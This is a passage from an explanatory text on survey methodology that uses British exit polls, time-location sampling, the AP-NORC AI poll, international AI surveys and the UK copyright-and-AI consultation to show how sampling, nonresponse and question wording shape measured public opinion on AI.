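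Street interviews may affect officials less than ordinary viewers, because many officials can commission a poll or ask their staff to find one, and they often already have firm opinions on the subject. But a new question about AI may have no polls yet, and an official who has to answer a reporter the next morning may have little evidence of public opinion besides the interviews. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen groups of legislators different versions of a news item about AI and asking each group what most voters want.

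## Street sampling with a selection rule: the British exit poll

An official who has no poll would get better evidence from street interviews if a rule, rather than the reporter, decided whom to stop. The exit poll at British general elections works this way. Interviewers stand outside polling stations and ask people how they have just voted. The BBC, ITV and Sky News jointly pay for the poll and publish a forecast of each party's seats in the House of Commons at 10pm, when voting ends. For the election of 4 July 2024, the polling company Ipsos sent teams of up to three interviewers to 133 polling stations from 7am to 10pm. They completed 21,514 interviews.

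### At the polling station

The pollsters return to the polling stations they used at the previous election wherever they can, and pick any new ones by judgement rather than at random. Curtice, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Surprise, surprise! (again)*, explain that Britain has some 40,000 polling stations but publishes no separate results for them. Nobody can therefore check that a draw contains the right mix of Labour and Conservative areas, and a purely random draw of 140 or so would be too imprecise to be useful. Roger Mortimore, who picked new stations for the polling company, said on the Governance Podcast before the 2019 election that he looked for a ward with balanced local election results, then used census data to find the most typical polling district in it.

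Inside the chosen district, the interviewers approach voters at a fixed interval, such as one in ten or one in twelve. Parker (2024) writes in *General Election 2024* that the pollsters set this interval in advance from the turnout they expect. In Mortimore's account the interval was five, and one member of the team counted voters with a mechanical clicker. Statisticians call this systematic sampling. If the interval is ten and the count starts at a random point, everyone who leaves the station has a one in ten chance of selection. Unlike drawing names from a hat, this method can never select two people who walk out together, which is an advantage here because couples often vote alike.

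Each selected voter marks a copy of the ballot paper in private, folds it and drops it into a box. In *What is an Exit Poll and how does it work?*, Clemence says few people refuse because there is only one question and they are approached face to face. Four in five of those approached in 2019 agreed to take part.

Mortimore said that interviewers replaced a person who refused with the next voter of the same sex and roughly the same age and class, and that the pollsters checked for differences between the voters first selected and their substitutes. This substitution is not random, but it works if people who refuse vote like similar people who agree to take part. *Exit polling in a cold climate* (Curtice and Firth, 2008) reports that for the 2005 exit poll, when about one voter in six refused, the analysts also had the interviewers' guesses about how those people had voted.

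Postal voters don't walk past the interviewer, so they have no chance of being selected. According to a guide in the NZ Herald, absentee and early votes made up 21% of the total at the 2019 election. The exit poll is therefore not a probability sample of British voters, even though the choice of voters at each station is close to random.

### From 133 stations to 650 seats

The 2024 exit poll averaged about 160 interviews per polling station. Curtice and colleagues recommend thinking of an exit poll as a small sample of polling stations, however many voters it includes. Since 2005 the analysts have dealt with the small number of stations by estimating how much each party's support has changed since the last election, because that change varies much less from place to place than the support itself.

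Some invented figures show how much this helps. Suppose Labour's share of the vote has a standard deviation of 15 points across stations, while the change in its share has a standard deviation of only 4. If the 133 stations were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points for Labour's average share and 1.2 points for the average change. The margin for the change is smaller even though subtracting one set of 160 interviews from another adds noise.

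Measuring change also removes any bias that stays constant. Suppose Labour voters at one station are more willing than others to fill in the mock ballot, which adds three points to Labour's measured share at both elections. If Labour's true share rose from 40% to 49%, the mock ballots would show a rise from 43% to 52%, the same nine-point increase. But if Conservative voters had become more reluctant to take part since the last election, the analysts would mistake some of that reluctance for lost votes.

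The analysts then look for kinds of constituency where the change was unusually large or small. On election night in 2024, John Curtice, who leads the team, wrote that the Conservatives seemed to have suffered heavily in places where more than a third of households had a mortgage. A statistical model uses such patterns to predict the change in almost every constituency in Great Britain, including those with no interviewers, and adds it to that constituency's previous result. This was harder than usual in 2024 because officials had redrawn the constituency boundaries, so the analysts needed estimates of how the new areas had voted in 2019.

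The last stage turns the predicted vote shares into each party's chance of winning each seat, then adds up each party's chances. A party with a 10% chance in each of 50 seats is forecast to win five of them, although the model doesn't identify which five.

This modelling is not random, and it greatly affects the forecast. In 2017, a model that assumed the same change everywhere would have predicted 300 seats for the Conservatives. The team's model, which allowed for factors such as how an area had voted in the Brexit referendum, predicted 314 from the same interviews. The Conservatives won 318.

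The 2024 forecast below comes from the live page of the BBC's *Election 2024* (2024).

| Party | Forecast at 10pm | Seats won | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 410 | 412 | −2 |
| Conservative | 131 | 121 | +10 |
| Liberal Democrat | 61 | 72 | −11 |
| Reform UK | 13 | 5 | +8 |
| Scottish National Party | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Green | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Others | 19 | 23 | −4 |

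(Labour's 412 includes the Speaker of the House of Commons. UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain* leaves the Speaker out and gives Labour 411.)

The forecast was right about the Labour landslide, and the average error for the seven named parties was just under five seats. The tiny error for Labour was partly luck. Firth (2019), in *Why we should trust the exit poll*, expected errors of roughly 5 to 15 seats for the main parties and called the closest forecasts of earlier years "unwarrantably accurate". The errors for the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats are about the size Firth expected. Within 20 minutes of publication, Curtice warned that the figure for Reform was highly uncertain because the party had a small chance of winning in many places. The "others" include 18 seats in Northern Ireland, which the poll does not cover, and the forecast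 for this group was four seats too low because of independents. Mortimore had said that a national poll cannot pick up unusual contests in one or two constituencies.

Exit polls did worse before the analysts began measuring change. In 1992 the BBC and ITN ran separate polls, and both forecast that no party would win a majority, but the Conservatives did. So the rule for stopping voters is only part of the reason for the recent record. The analysts also start from an official count of how every area voted last time. A researcher asking about AI in the street has no such count, and so needs a better way to choose the places. There will also be no official result the next morning to check the findings against.

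### Drawing places and times at random

Public health researchers often study groups that appear on no list, such as drug users or homeless people. They can reach these groups by time-location sampling, which *Design-based inference in time-location sampling* (Leon, Jauffret-Roustide and Le Strat, 2015) describes as three random draws. The researchers list the places where members of the group go and randomly choose some. For each chosen place, they list the time slots in the survey period, such as half-days, and randomly choose some of those. Then they go to each place at the chosen times and select people as they arrive, usually at a fixed interval. *Implementation of a sample design for a survey of program participants* (Siegfried, DeMatteis and Gollapudi, 2023) notes that this takes at least two people on site, one to count and select and one to recruit.

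The chance that the researchers select a person on any one visit is the product of the three sampling fractions:

chance per visit = (places drawn / places listed) × (slots drawn / slots listed) × (people selected / people arriving)

If researchers draw 10 of 50 places, 2 of 20 half-days at each, and every fifth arrival, each arrival's chance of selection is 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 250. But some people visit much more often than others, so they have more chances of being selected.

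Suppose 1,000 adults visit the Saturday market in the town with the AI parking appeals over four weeks. Of these, 200 come every Saturday and 800 come only once, spread evenly over the month. The council picks one of the four Saturdays at random. All 200 weekly visitors will be there, along with 200 of the monthly visitors, and an interviewer who stops every fifth adult gets 40 of each. A weekly visitor had a 1 in 5 chance of being stopped, while a monthly visitor also needed to be there on the chosen Saturday, a 1 in 4 chance, which makes 1 in 20 overall. Because weekly visitors were four times as likely to be interviewed, each of their answers should count a quarter as much.

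Suppose 70% of the weekly visitors and 30% of the monthly visitors favour the AI system, perhaps because the weekly visitors park in town often and want quick appeals.

| | Interviews | In favour | Weight | Weighted interviews | Weighted in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly visitors | 40 | 28 | 1/4 | 10 | 7 |
| Monthly visitors | 40 | 12 | 1 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | | 50 | 19 |

The raw figure is 40 out of 80, or 50% in favour. The weighted figure is 19 out of 50, or 38%, which is the true share among the market's 1,000 visitors (140 weekly and 240 monthly supporters).

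The correction can be just as large in practice. Jacobson, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing malaria risk at night-time venues in a low-transmission setting*, surveyed people at bars and evening church services in north-eastern Namibia, at places and times drawn at random. Of the 466 people who answered the question about attendance, 294, or 63%, went to that type of venue at least weekly. After weighting, the estimate fell to 29%. Without the weights, a reader would have concluded that most people who go to these venues are regulars. The weights also adjusted for the share of people present whom interviewers reached at each session.

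The method depends on people remembering how often they visit. Leon and colleagues point out that respondents forget, confuse one centre with another or suspect the interviewer of checking up on them, so researchers ask only a few questions about a short recent period. Even so, Leon and colleagues found that the corrected estimates stayed unbiased when people misreported their visits, while estimates that ignored how often people visited could be badly wrong.

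### The mall intercept

Market researchers also stop people in public places, most often in shopping centres. In a typical mall intercept, an interviewer approaches shoppers, asks a few screening questions and interviews those who fit, often until a quota is full. This is convenience sampling, or taking whoever is easiest to reach. The company usually picks a mall that will let it in, and the interviewer picks the shoppers. Regular visitors are again more likely to meet the interviewer, as are people who stay longer. Nobody records the shoppers' chances of selection, so researchers can't work out the right weights afterwards.

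Researchers could get a proper sample from malls by choosing the malls, entrances and hours at random, stopping every twentieth adult and asking about earlier visits. Even academic surveys often lack such a rule. *A systematic review of literature on substance use in nightlife settings* found that in 31% of the studies it covered, researchers approached every nth person. In some others, they recruited people who came up to an information booth, so respondents selected themselves.

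### What a rule would add to street interviews about AI

A newspaper or a city council could apply time-location sampling to opinions about AI in San Francisco. It would list station entrances, supermarkets, parks, libraries and clinics, draw places and hours at random, and have interviewers approach every twentieth adult. They would ask where each person lives and how often they had been to any of the listed places in the past week. Unlike informal street interviews, this would support an estimate with a margin of error. The margin would be wider than usual because people who use the same place at the same hour tend to be alike. Jacobson and colleagues assumed in their planning that this clustering would double the variance, which would make 1,000 interviews only as precise as 500 from a simple random sample and widen the margin from 3.1 to 4.4 points. As in any survey, the margin would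 not cover errors from refusals.

The estimate would describe San Franciscans who pass through the listed places during the survey period, and they may differ from other San Franciscans. In Namibia, 17% of the people at bars and evening services had recently spent a night away from home, compared with 9% in a household survey of the same area. Weighting by visits cannot correct for this, because people who never visit the listed places are never interviewed.

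To describe all adults in the city, the researchers would need every adult to have a known, nonzero chance of passing through a listed place at a listed time. Siegfried and colleagues came close to this for a much narrower population: women enrolling in WIC, an American nutrition programme for mothers and young children. At the time, all of these women had to enrol in person at a WIC site, and each new enrolment counted only once, so there were no repeat visits to correct for. The team still had to leave out small sites and some overseas territories, and their estimates cover only people who enrolled during the 20 weeks of recruitment.

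No set of streets and shops covers everyone in a city, so it matters how many people are missed. If 90% of adults pass through the listed places and half of those are worried about AI, then between 45% and 55% of all adults are worried, whatever the other 10% think. If only 60% pass through, the range is 30% to 70%. These ranges don't account for chance error or refusals. A longer list of places would narrow them, but it would still miss people who are housebound or in hospital, and those who drive from a garage at home to a garage at work. Sampling by address gives most of these people a chance of being selected.

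## A national probability survey: the AP-NORC poll on AI of October 2026

The AP-NORC poll on AI reached people through their home addresses. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026 and published the results on 8 October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The Associated Press story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reports that 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow".

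The usual formula gives a margin of 2.1 points for a simple random sample of 2,140 people. AP-NORC's margin is wider mainly because some respondents' answers count for more than others', which makes the total less stable. A simple random sample of about 1,140 people would have been just as precise. Even with the wider margin, the bottom of the range is 61%, so chance error alone cannot plausibly explain the majority.

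### One household, from address to answer

NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) describes how households are selected for the panel used in the poll. NORC divided the country into 1,917 areas and chose 126 of them, taking the 38 largest automatically. Within those areas it drew 1,514 neighbourhoods and listed the homes in each, mostly from postal records, and sent staff to find homes where those records were poor. The list contains almost three million households, and NORC estimates that a list made this way covers over 97% of the country's household population. It supplied 62% of the panel's active households, and most of the others come from postal addresses elsewhere.

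NORC draws the renter's address at random and sends a postcard, an information pack and two reminders. About 6% of households join the panel at this stage, but the renter throws everything away. NORC then randomly selects one in five of the households that did not join, sends them a courier package, offers them more money and has an interviewer visit. About 28% of these households join, including the renter's.

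The follow-up makes the recruitment rate confusing because the weighted rate is much higher than the share of households that join. Out of 1,000 households, 60 join at first. NORC follows up with 188 of the other 940, and about 53 of them join, for a total of 113, or 11%. But the 188 were a random fifth of those who had not joined, so each of the 53 represents five households, which makes the weighted recruitment rate about 32%. NORC's actual weighted rate for the years with follow-up is 32.9%. In 2015, it recruited about 7,000 households from around 60,000 addresses, or 12% before weighting.

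NORC found that people who joined the panel only after the follow-up were more conservative, less interested in the news and less knowledgeable about science than those who joined at once. Without them, the poll would probably overestimate how closely Americans follow AI.

Members receive two or three survey invitations a month. For each poll, NORC selects members at random within groups defined by age, sex, education and race, and it selects the renter in September. The table uses invented selection probabilities to show how many adults the renter's answer represents.

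| Step | Chance | Who or what decides | Adults represented so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC draws the address | 1 in 200 | Random draw | 200 |
| NORC picks it for follow-up | 1 in 5 | Random draw | 1,000 |
| The renter joins the panel | 1 in 4 | The renter | 4,000 |
| NORC draws the renter for this poll | 1 in 10 | Random draw | 40,000 |
| The renter answers | 1 in 3 | The renter | 120,000 |

NORC knows the exact chance of selection in each of the three random draws. It has to estimate the chance that a household joins from how many similar households joined, and the chance that a member answers from how many similar members answered. It then adjusts all the weights until the sample matches official figures.

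### Random invitations, few acceptances

The random draws protect the poll from the kind of error that ruined the council's website poll on parking appeals. NORC chooses whom to invite to AmeriSpeak, so nobody can join just to complain about AI. The renter joined for surveys on all kinds of subjects, possibly years before anyone wrote a question about the speed of AI. The decision to take part should therefore have little to do with opinions about AI, which keeps the correlation in Kohler's formula small.

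But most of the people NORC selects never answer. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for its July poll, which used the same panel, gives a recruitment rate of 24.9% and a completion rate of 29.7%, which multiply to a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. For its June poll, AP-NORC (2026) reported 8.7%. These rates don't account for households that joined the panel and later dropped out. NORC has followed this industry practice since 2025, though it argues that the industry should count them.

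The Pew Research Center runs a similar panel and does count dropouts in its cumulative response rate. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 92% of members invited to an August survey answered it, but the cumulative rate was 3%. A sceptic could fairly call such a panel a group of randomly invited volunteers.

Differences in who responds could shift the result. Suppose 8% of the people who think AI is developing too fast answered the poll, but 6% of everyone else did. Then a true figure of 57% would come out as 64%. If the response rates were reversed, a true figure of 70% would also come out as 64%.

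Defenders of these polls reply that such gaps are usually small after weighting. *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) collected 59 studies that had independent information about the people who did not respond. It found that a survey's response rate was a poor guide to its errors, which varied widely between questions in the same survey. But nearly all of those surveys had far higher response rates than AP-NORC's, so they can't show what happens at 7%.

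*Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys* (2012) examined a Pew telephone survey with a similar response rate, 9%. The survey's results were close to government figures on matters such as home ownership, but 55% of respondents said they had volunteered in the past year, compared with 27% in a large government survey. People who volunteer also seem more likely to answer surveys, and weighting by age and education did not remove the difference.

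Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, checked three address-based panels against 28 known figures. The panels' average error was 2.6 points, less than half that of the opt-in samples in the study.

There is no official count of how many Americans think AI is developing too fast, so nobody can check the 64% directly. For a 50–50 split to show up as 64%, a 14-point error, people who think AI is developing too fast would have to be 1.8 times as likely to answer as others of the same age, sex, region and education. The volunteering example shows that errors this large happen, but answering a survey is itself a kind of volunteering, whereas it has no obvious link to opinions about the speed of AI. The majority is probably real, but the second digit of "64%" is not very reliable.

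Pollsters can get a higher response rate if they have more time. Pew Research Center (2026) got a 30% response rate in a survey that let people answer online, on paper or by telephone, and almost half of the 5,511 respondents chose paper. That fieldwork ran from late January to mid-June. AP-NORC finished its fieldwork in five days, which suits a subject that changes as quickly as AI.

### Too fast for whom?

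The poll's question about speed does not measure how worried people are about AI. Ortutay and Sanders quote Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who fears that people will overuse AI and become lazy but says "the speed doesn't really bother me". Someone like Opp could answer "about right" and still be worried about AI.

The answer options matter too. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked a similar question that offered "not sure" as an answer. Its results, from *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), appear here beside AP-NORC's.

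| Answer | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | – |

News in the seven months between the two polls may have changed some answers, but the simplest explanation for the pattern is that people without a firm view chose "about right" or "too slow" when "not sure" wasn't an option. If so, few of the people who answered "too fast" were guessing.

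The differences between groups are less stable. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) had found 71% and 66%, a gap of five. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel, which may explain part of the difference. President Trump has spoken against slowing AI down, so Republicans may also have changed their minds over the summer. The polls also differ on age. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. In YouGov's, adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to think the pace about right (28% against 18%). A reporter could safely write that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but should be more careful about writing that Democrats or the young are especially likely to think so.

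### Two surveys of 37 countries

In September 2026, two international surveys seemed to contradict each other. The Pew survey that Lippert reported on found more concern than excitement about AI in most of its 37 countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) came out five days later and also covered 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. An editor could have given readers opposite impressions of world opinion, depending on which survey ran beside that month's street interviews.

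The questions explain much of this. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers an earlier round in 25 countries, reports medians of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both. A second pollster might instead ask whether people's feelings are positive or negative overall. If those medians were one country's results, the positive side would lead if more than 30 of the 42 points in the middle went to "positive", even with no change in anyone's views.

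This is plausible because many people have both feelings. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same people. Someone can also be glad that AI exists but uneasy about how much of daily life it is taking over, and Pew's wording directs attention to the unease.

Pew and Gallup also surveyed different sets of countries. Pew covered high- and middle-income countries. Gallup's 37 are the first results from a planned 140, and *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell had not yet seen figures for Germany or France. A count of countries also gives Malta as much weight as the United States, so "34 of 37" doesn't show what share of the world's people feel positive.

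Gallup deliberately leaves some people out of some of its figures. Chalfant notes that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but only among adults who knew about AI. In the median country, 19% did not know about it. Gallup's Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that's easy in one country may confuse people in another where few have used AI.

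Interviewing methods probably explain less. Pew Research Center (2026) used telephone, face-to-face and online interviews for its international survey that spring, and Gallup directed some of them.

The two surveys agree more about which countries are worried. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup found that negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, but that worry was also high in Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and several other Western countries. Pew Research Center (2026) similarly found that 52% of US adults in June were more concerned than excited about AI, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Comparing countries that answered the same question is safer than using either survey to decide whether the world is for or against AI.

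### Opinions formed on the spot

Some people have no opinion on a subject until an interviewer asks for one. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. If everyone either had a fixed opinion or tossed a coin, 30% with fixed opinions would produce that result (30% plus half of the remaining 70%).

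Converse found that people's answers on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business differed about as much after two years as after four. This is what one would expect if a few people had firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. If people had instead been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more after four years.

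Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed much of the instability in people's answers to vague questions. A person with a steady, moderate view may answer a badly worded question one way in one year and the other way two years later. This explanation is kinder to the public and probably right for many people, but it gives a pollster no more reason to rely on a single answer.

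In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which the researchers had made up, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. The share fell to roughly a tenth or less when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the matter.

People who guess at a poll question look for clues. If they tossed a coin instead, they would only pull results towards 50%, and the poll would understate the majority among people who had thought about the subject. In 1995, the Washington Post asked about the same imaginary law, telling some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal it and others that Republicans in Congress did. 43% gave an opinion, and Democrats and Republicans tended to follow their own side. Schuman and Presser found that people asked about real but obscure bills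 worked out from a bill's name what it might do and judged that. We can learn something about people's loyalties and general outlook from such answers, but little about their support for the law itself.

### Asking the public about technical rules

Few people have had reason to think about licences for AI developers or how much computing power should trigger a compulsory safety test. When a poll asks about such rules, people may therefore answer a simpler question, such as whether AI companies can be trusted.

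Suppose a poll finds that 60% of adults support a "safety threshold" for large AI models. A third of the respondents had never heard of the idea, and 80% of them said yes because safety sounds good. They account for 27 of the 60 percentage points. The other 33 come from the two-thirds who already had an opinion, so they were evenly split. A legislator who reads only the headline would expect a law setting such a threshold to be popular, then find that the people who follow the subject are divided.

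The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. These figures add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. Someone could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but the overlap suggests that many people were expressing a general wish for caution rather than choosing between two policies.

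AP-NORC's questions about priorities have a related limit. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they never had to say how much economic growth they would give up for either.

Letting people answer "not sure" helps. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did this when it asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. On another of its questions about AI, with answers from "very positive" to "very negative", 23% of people who did not use AI chose "not sure", compared with 5% of heavy users. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), based on an opt-in sample of 5,154 adults, found that using AI seemed to raise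 people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Heavy users may therefore choose an answer other than "not sure" about a technical rule and still be guessing.

A pollster can directly measure how much respondents are guessing. Half the sample could hear a proposal to test every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the other half could hear the same proposal with a threshold of 10²⁶, ten times as high. If support is the same in both halves, a legislator can't use the poll to choose between the two numbers. The pollster could also add an invented AI law to the questionnaire and see how many people support it. Another approach is to give people time and information before asking, as citizens' panels do.

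Most people need no technical knowledge to say what a rule should achieve. The council in the town with the AI parking appeals could usefully ask a random sample of residents whether a human official should review every appeal, or how long they would wait for that review. It would learn much less by asking them what error rate the number-plate software should have.

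## An open consultation: copyright and AI in Britain

In December 2024, the British government invited anyone to comment on a technical question about AI and copyright. Companies train AI models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright, and training usually involves copying them. In Britain, developers generally need the copyright owners' permission to copy their work. Many train their models in the United States instead, where they argue that the law lets them copy without asking. The government said it wanted to give developers easier access to material while letting creators control their work and seek payment for it.

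The British government consulted on four options between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025. The first was to leave the law alone, and the second was to strengthen copyright so that developers needed a licence in all cases. The third was a broad exception for data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material, so that developers could copy works without permission. The government preferred the fourth, a similar exception with an opt-out. A photographer who objected to AI training would have to say so in a form that software can read, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that automated visitors should avoid.

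### Who replied and what they chose

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. The government's December progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives 10,112 for the online form. Respondents included creators, publishers, AI developers, academics, museums and lawyers. Over 3,000 responses were based on template letters or survey answers that campaigning organisations write for their supporters to send.

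The progress statement reported only what online respondents chose. For the final report, officials also tried to work out which option each email favoured.

| Option | Online responses | Online and email |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| No change | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception | 0.5% | Very few |

Online, licensing in all cases was more than 12 times as popular as no change. But if officials left the online answers as they were, the two sets of percentages imply that about 430 emails favoured each option.

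Officials wrote in the progress statement that the split "partly reflects the large response" from individual creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions. The overall percentages therefore depended heavily on how many people from each sector replied. If, for example, 95% of creative respondents and 20% of technology respondents wanted licensing in all cases, overall support would be 87.5% with nine creative respondents for every one from technology, but 57.5% with equal numbers.

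The written answers also showed that the two most popular options overlapped. Many people who chose licensing in all cases thought copyright law was already strong enough. They wanted help enforcing it, above all a requirement that developers disclose their training data. A minister who saw only the 88% figure could easily have concluded that respondents wanted stricter copyright law.

In March 2026, the government announced that it no longer preferred the exception with an opt-out. It gave three reasons: the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries. Parliament had also argued about copyright and AI while the consultation was open, so we can't tell how much the responses contributed to the government's decision.

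The government did not adopt the most popular option either. It said there was no consensus and that it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that the changes would work. In the meantime, it would gather more evidence and work with industry on best practice for disclosing training material. It also decided against applying British copyright law to models trained abroad, partly because some developers might then withdraw their models from Britain.

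### From 3% of responses to 3% of the public

The headline of TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* goes on to say that "just 3% of the public agree with its stance on copyright law changes". The body of the article correctly gives the 3% as a share of roughly 10,000 online responses. But it wrongly adds that the government's preference received the least support of the four options, when the broad exception received 0.5%.

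MusicRadar's *The government must now unilaterally drop its anti-creator, anti-business proposal* says that "the UK public backs tougher laws". It gives the result as 88% of the 11,500 people who replied, but the 88% covers only the online responses.

A bigger problem is that the 3% is a share of responses, not of people. UK Music, which represents much of the country's music industry, responded, as did individual musicians. TechUK responded on behalf of technology companies. A count of responses gives each of these organisations the same weight as one illustrator.

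Even if each response had come from a different private citizen, self-selection could easily have produced the result. Britain has about 55 million adults. Suppose only 40% of them, or 22 million, wanted licensing in all cases. To produce the online result, about one in 2,500 of these supporters would have had to reply, compared with one in 27,000 of everyone else, making supporters 11 times as likely to reply as other people. That is quite plausible here, because people with a professional interest, such as novelists, had an obvious reason to reply and few other adults had any. The creative industries employ more than two million people in Britain, and if one in 200 of them had replied in favour of licensing, they would account for every such response.

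### What polls of British adults found

The public seems to agree with most respondents to the consultation about payment. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports on a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults, in which 67% said companies should have to pay for content they had used to train AI models and 9% said they should not. PRS for Music's *Creative Rights in AI Coalition calls on government* describes an earlier poll by YouGov and Reset Tech, published shortly before the consultation opened. In that poll, 72% said AI companies should be required to pay royalties to the creators of the text, audio or video they use for training.

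Among the 76% who took a side in the first poll, 88% favoured payment. Online support for licensing was also 88%, but the match is a coincidence because the two questions were different. The polls still suggest that most of the public agreed with most of the consultation's respondents about payment, which can happen even when a sample is unrepresentative. But nobody could have learned this from the 10,112 online responses alone, because they would have looked much the same if most of the public had disagreed.

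Another poll, conducted by Freshwater Strategy for the technology industry association CCIA, gives a different impression. CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reports that supporters of letting AI models learn from publicly available online content outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points. So at least 14% of the voters polled must have been in favour, whereas only 3.5% of online respondents to the consultation chose either of the exceptions.

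Supporters led by 37 points among people who use AI assistants, who made up 68% of the voters in the poll. Since the overall lead was 14 points, opponents must have led by about 35 points among everyone else. People's views on training seem to depend heavily on whether they use AI.

These polls are consistent with each other. CCIA's summary of its question mentions websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images, but not payment. Someone could reasonably think that models should be free to learn from public web pages and that companies should pay for the novels and songs they use. Each poll's wording also suited its sponsor. Cambridge University Press sells books, PRS for Music belongs to the coalition of rights holders that published the royalties poll, and CCIA represents technology companies.

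YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2026) also asked 9,816 British adults a more detailed question about when AI companies should be able to automatically extract publishers' and artists' work and use it for training. The most popular of the five answers got 44%, the same as when YouGov (2024) asked 5,406 adults the same question. No answer had a majority, but this doesn't mean that the public is divided on the principle, because several of the answers may reflect the same view of it.

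None of these polls offered people the consultation's four options, so the public's support for the government's preferred option is unknown.

### What a consultation is for

English courts judge consultations by the Gunning principles, which do not treat responses as votes. The principles are named after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. A public body must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time for them to do so, and conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. It may prefer one option from the start, as the government did here, provided it is willing to change its mind.

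A public body can therefore lawfully reject what 88% of respondents want if it has properly considered their reasons. It would be at greater legal risk if it ignored a single response that revealed a serious flaw in the plan. In the town with the AI parking appeals, such a response might come from the carer who drives a neighbour to hospital in borrowed cars.

The copyright consultation produced much of this kind of information. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had already licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it, which is evidence that a licensing market can work for small publishers. The Association of Independent Music reported that very few smaller developers had approached independent record labels. Other respondents asked what would happen to a work with several authors if only one of them opted out. OpenAI worried that if creators could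 opt out at any time, developers would have to keep checking their data, removing works and retraining their models.

Respondents also made conflicting predictions about how many copyright owners would opt out. Creators' groups predicted that opting out would be so burdensome that individuals and small businesses would rarely manage it, leaving most of their work available to use without permission. Several developers thought opting out could be made easy, and that so many owners would then do it that the exception would be nearly useless. Both groups opposed the government's plan, and the government cited its uncertainty about this question when it dropped the plan. A poll of the public could not have identified the problem, because hardly anyone outside these industries knows how opting out would work.

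Evidence from interested parties needs checking, since a trade association has an incentive to submit its most favourable figures. A consultation can also miss people with a stake in the decision. The UK government acknowledged in its March report that the responses from AI users may not reflect all the sectors that use the technology. A small accountancy firm that relies on an AI assistant might suffer if developers withdrew their models from Britain, but it had little reason to notice a consultation on copyright.

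### One letter from thousands of people

After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response without the help of AI. About 80 officials and analysts did the work, an average of 144 responses each. They recorded each template response individually, so 500 copies of a letter counted as 500 responses.

Licensing would still have had a large majority without the template responses. If 3,000 of them came through the online form and all favoured licensing in all cases, removing them would lower support for that option from 88% to 83% and raise support for the government's preferred option from 3% to just over 4%. Many of the other respondents may have heard about the consultation from the same campaigns, but they wrote their own answers.

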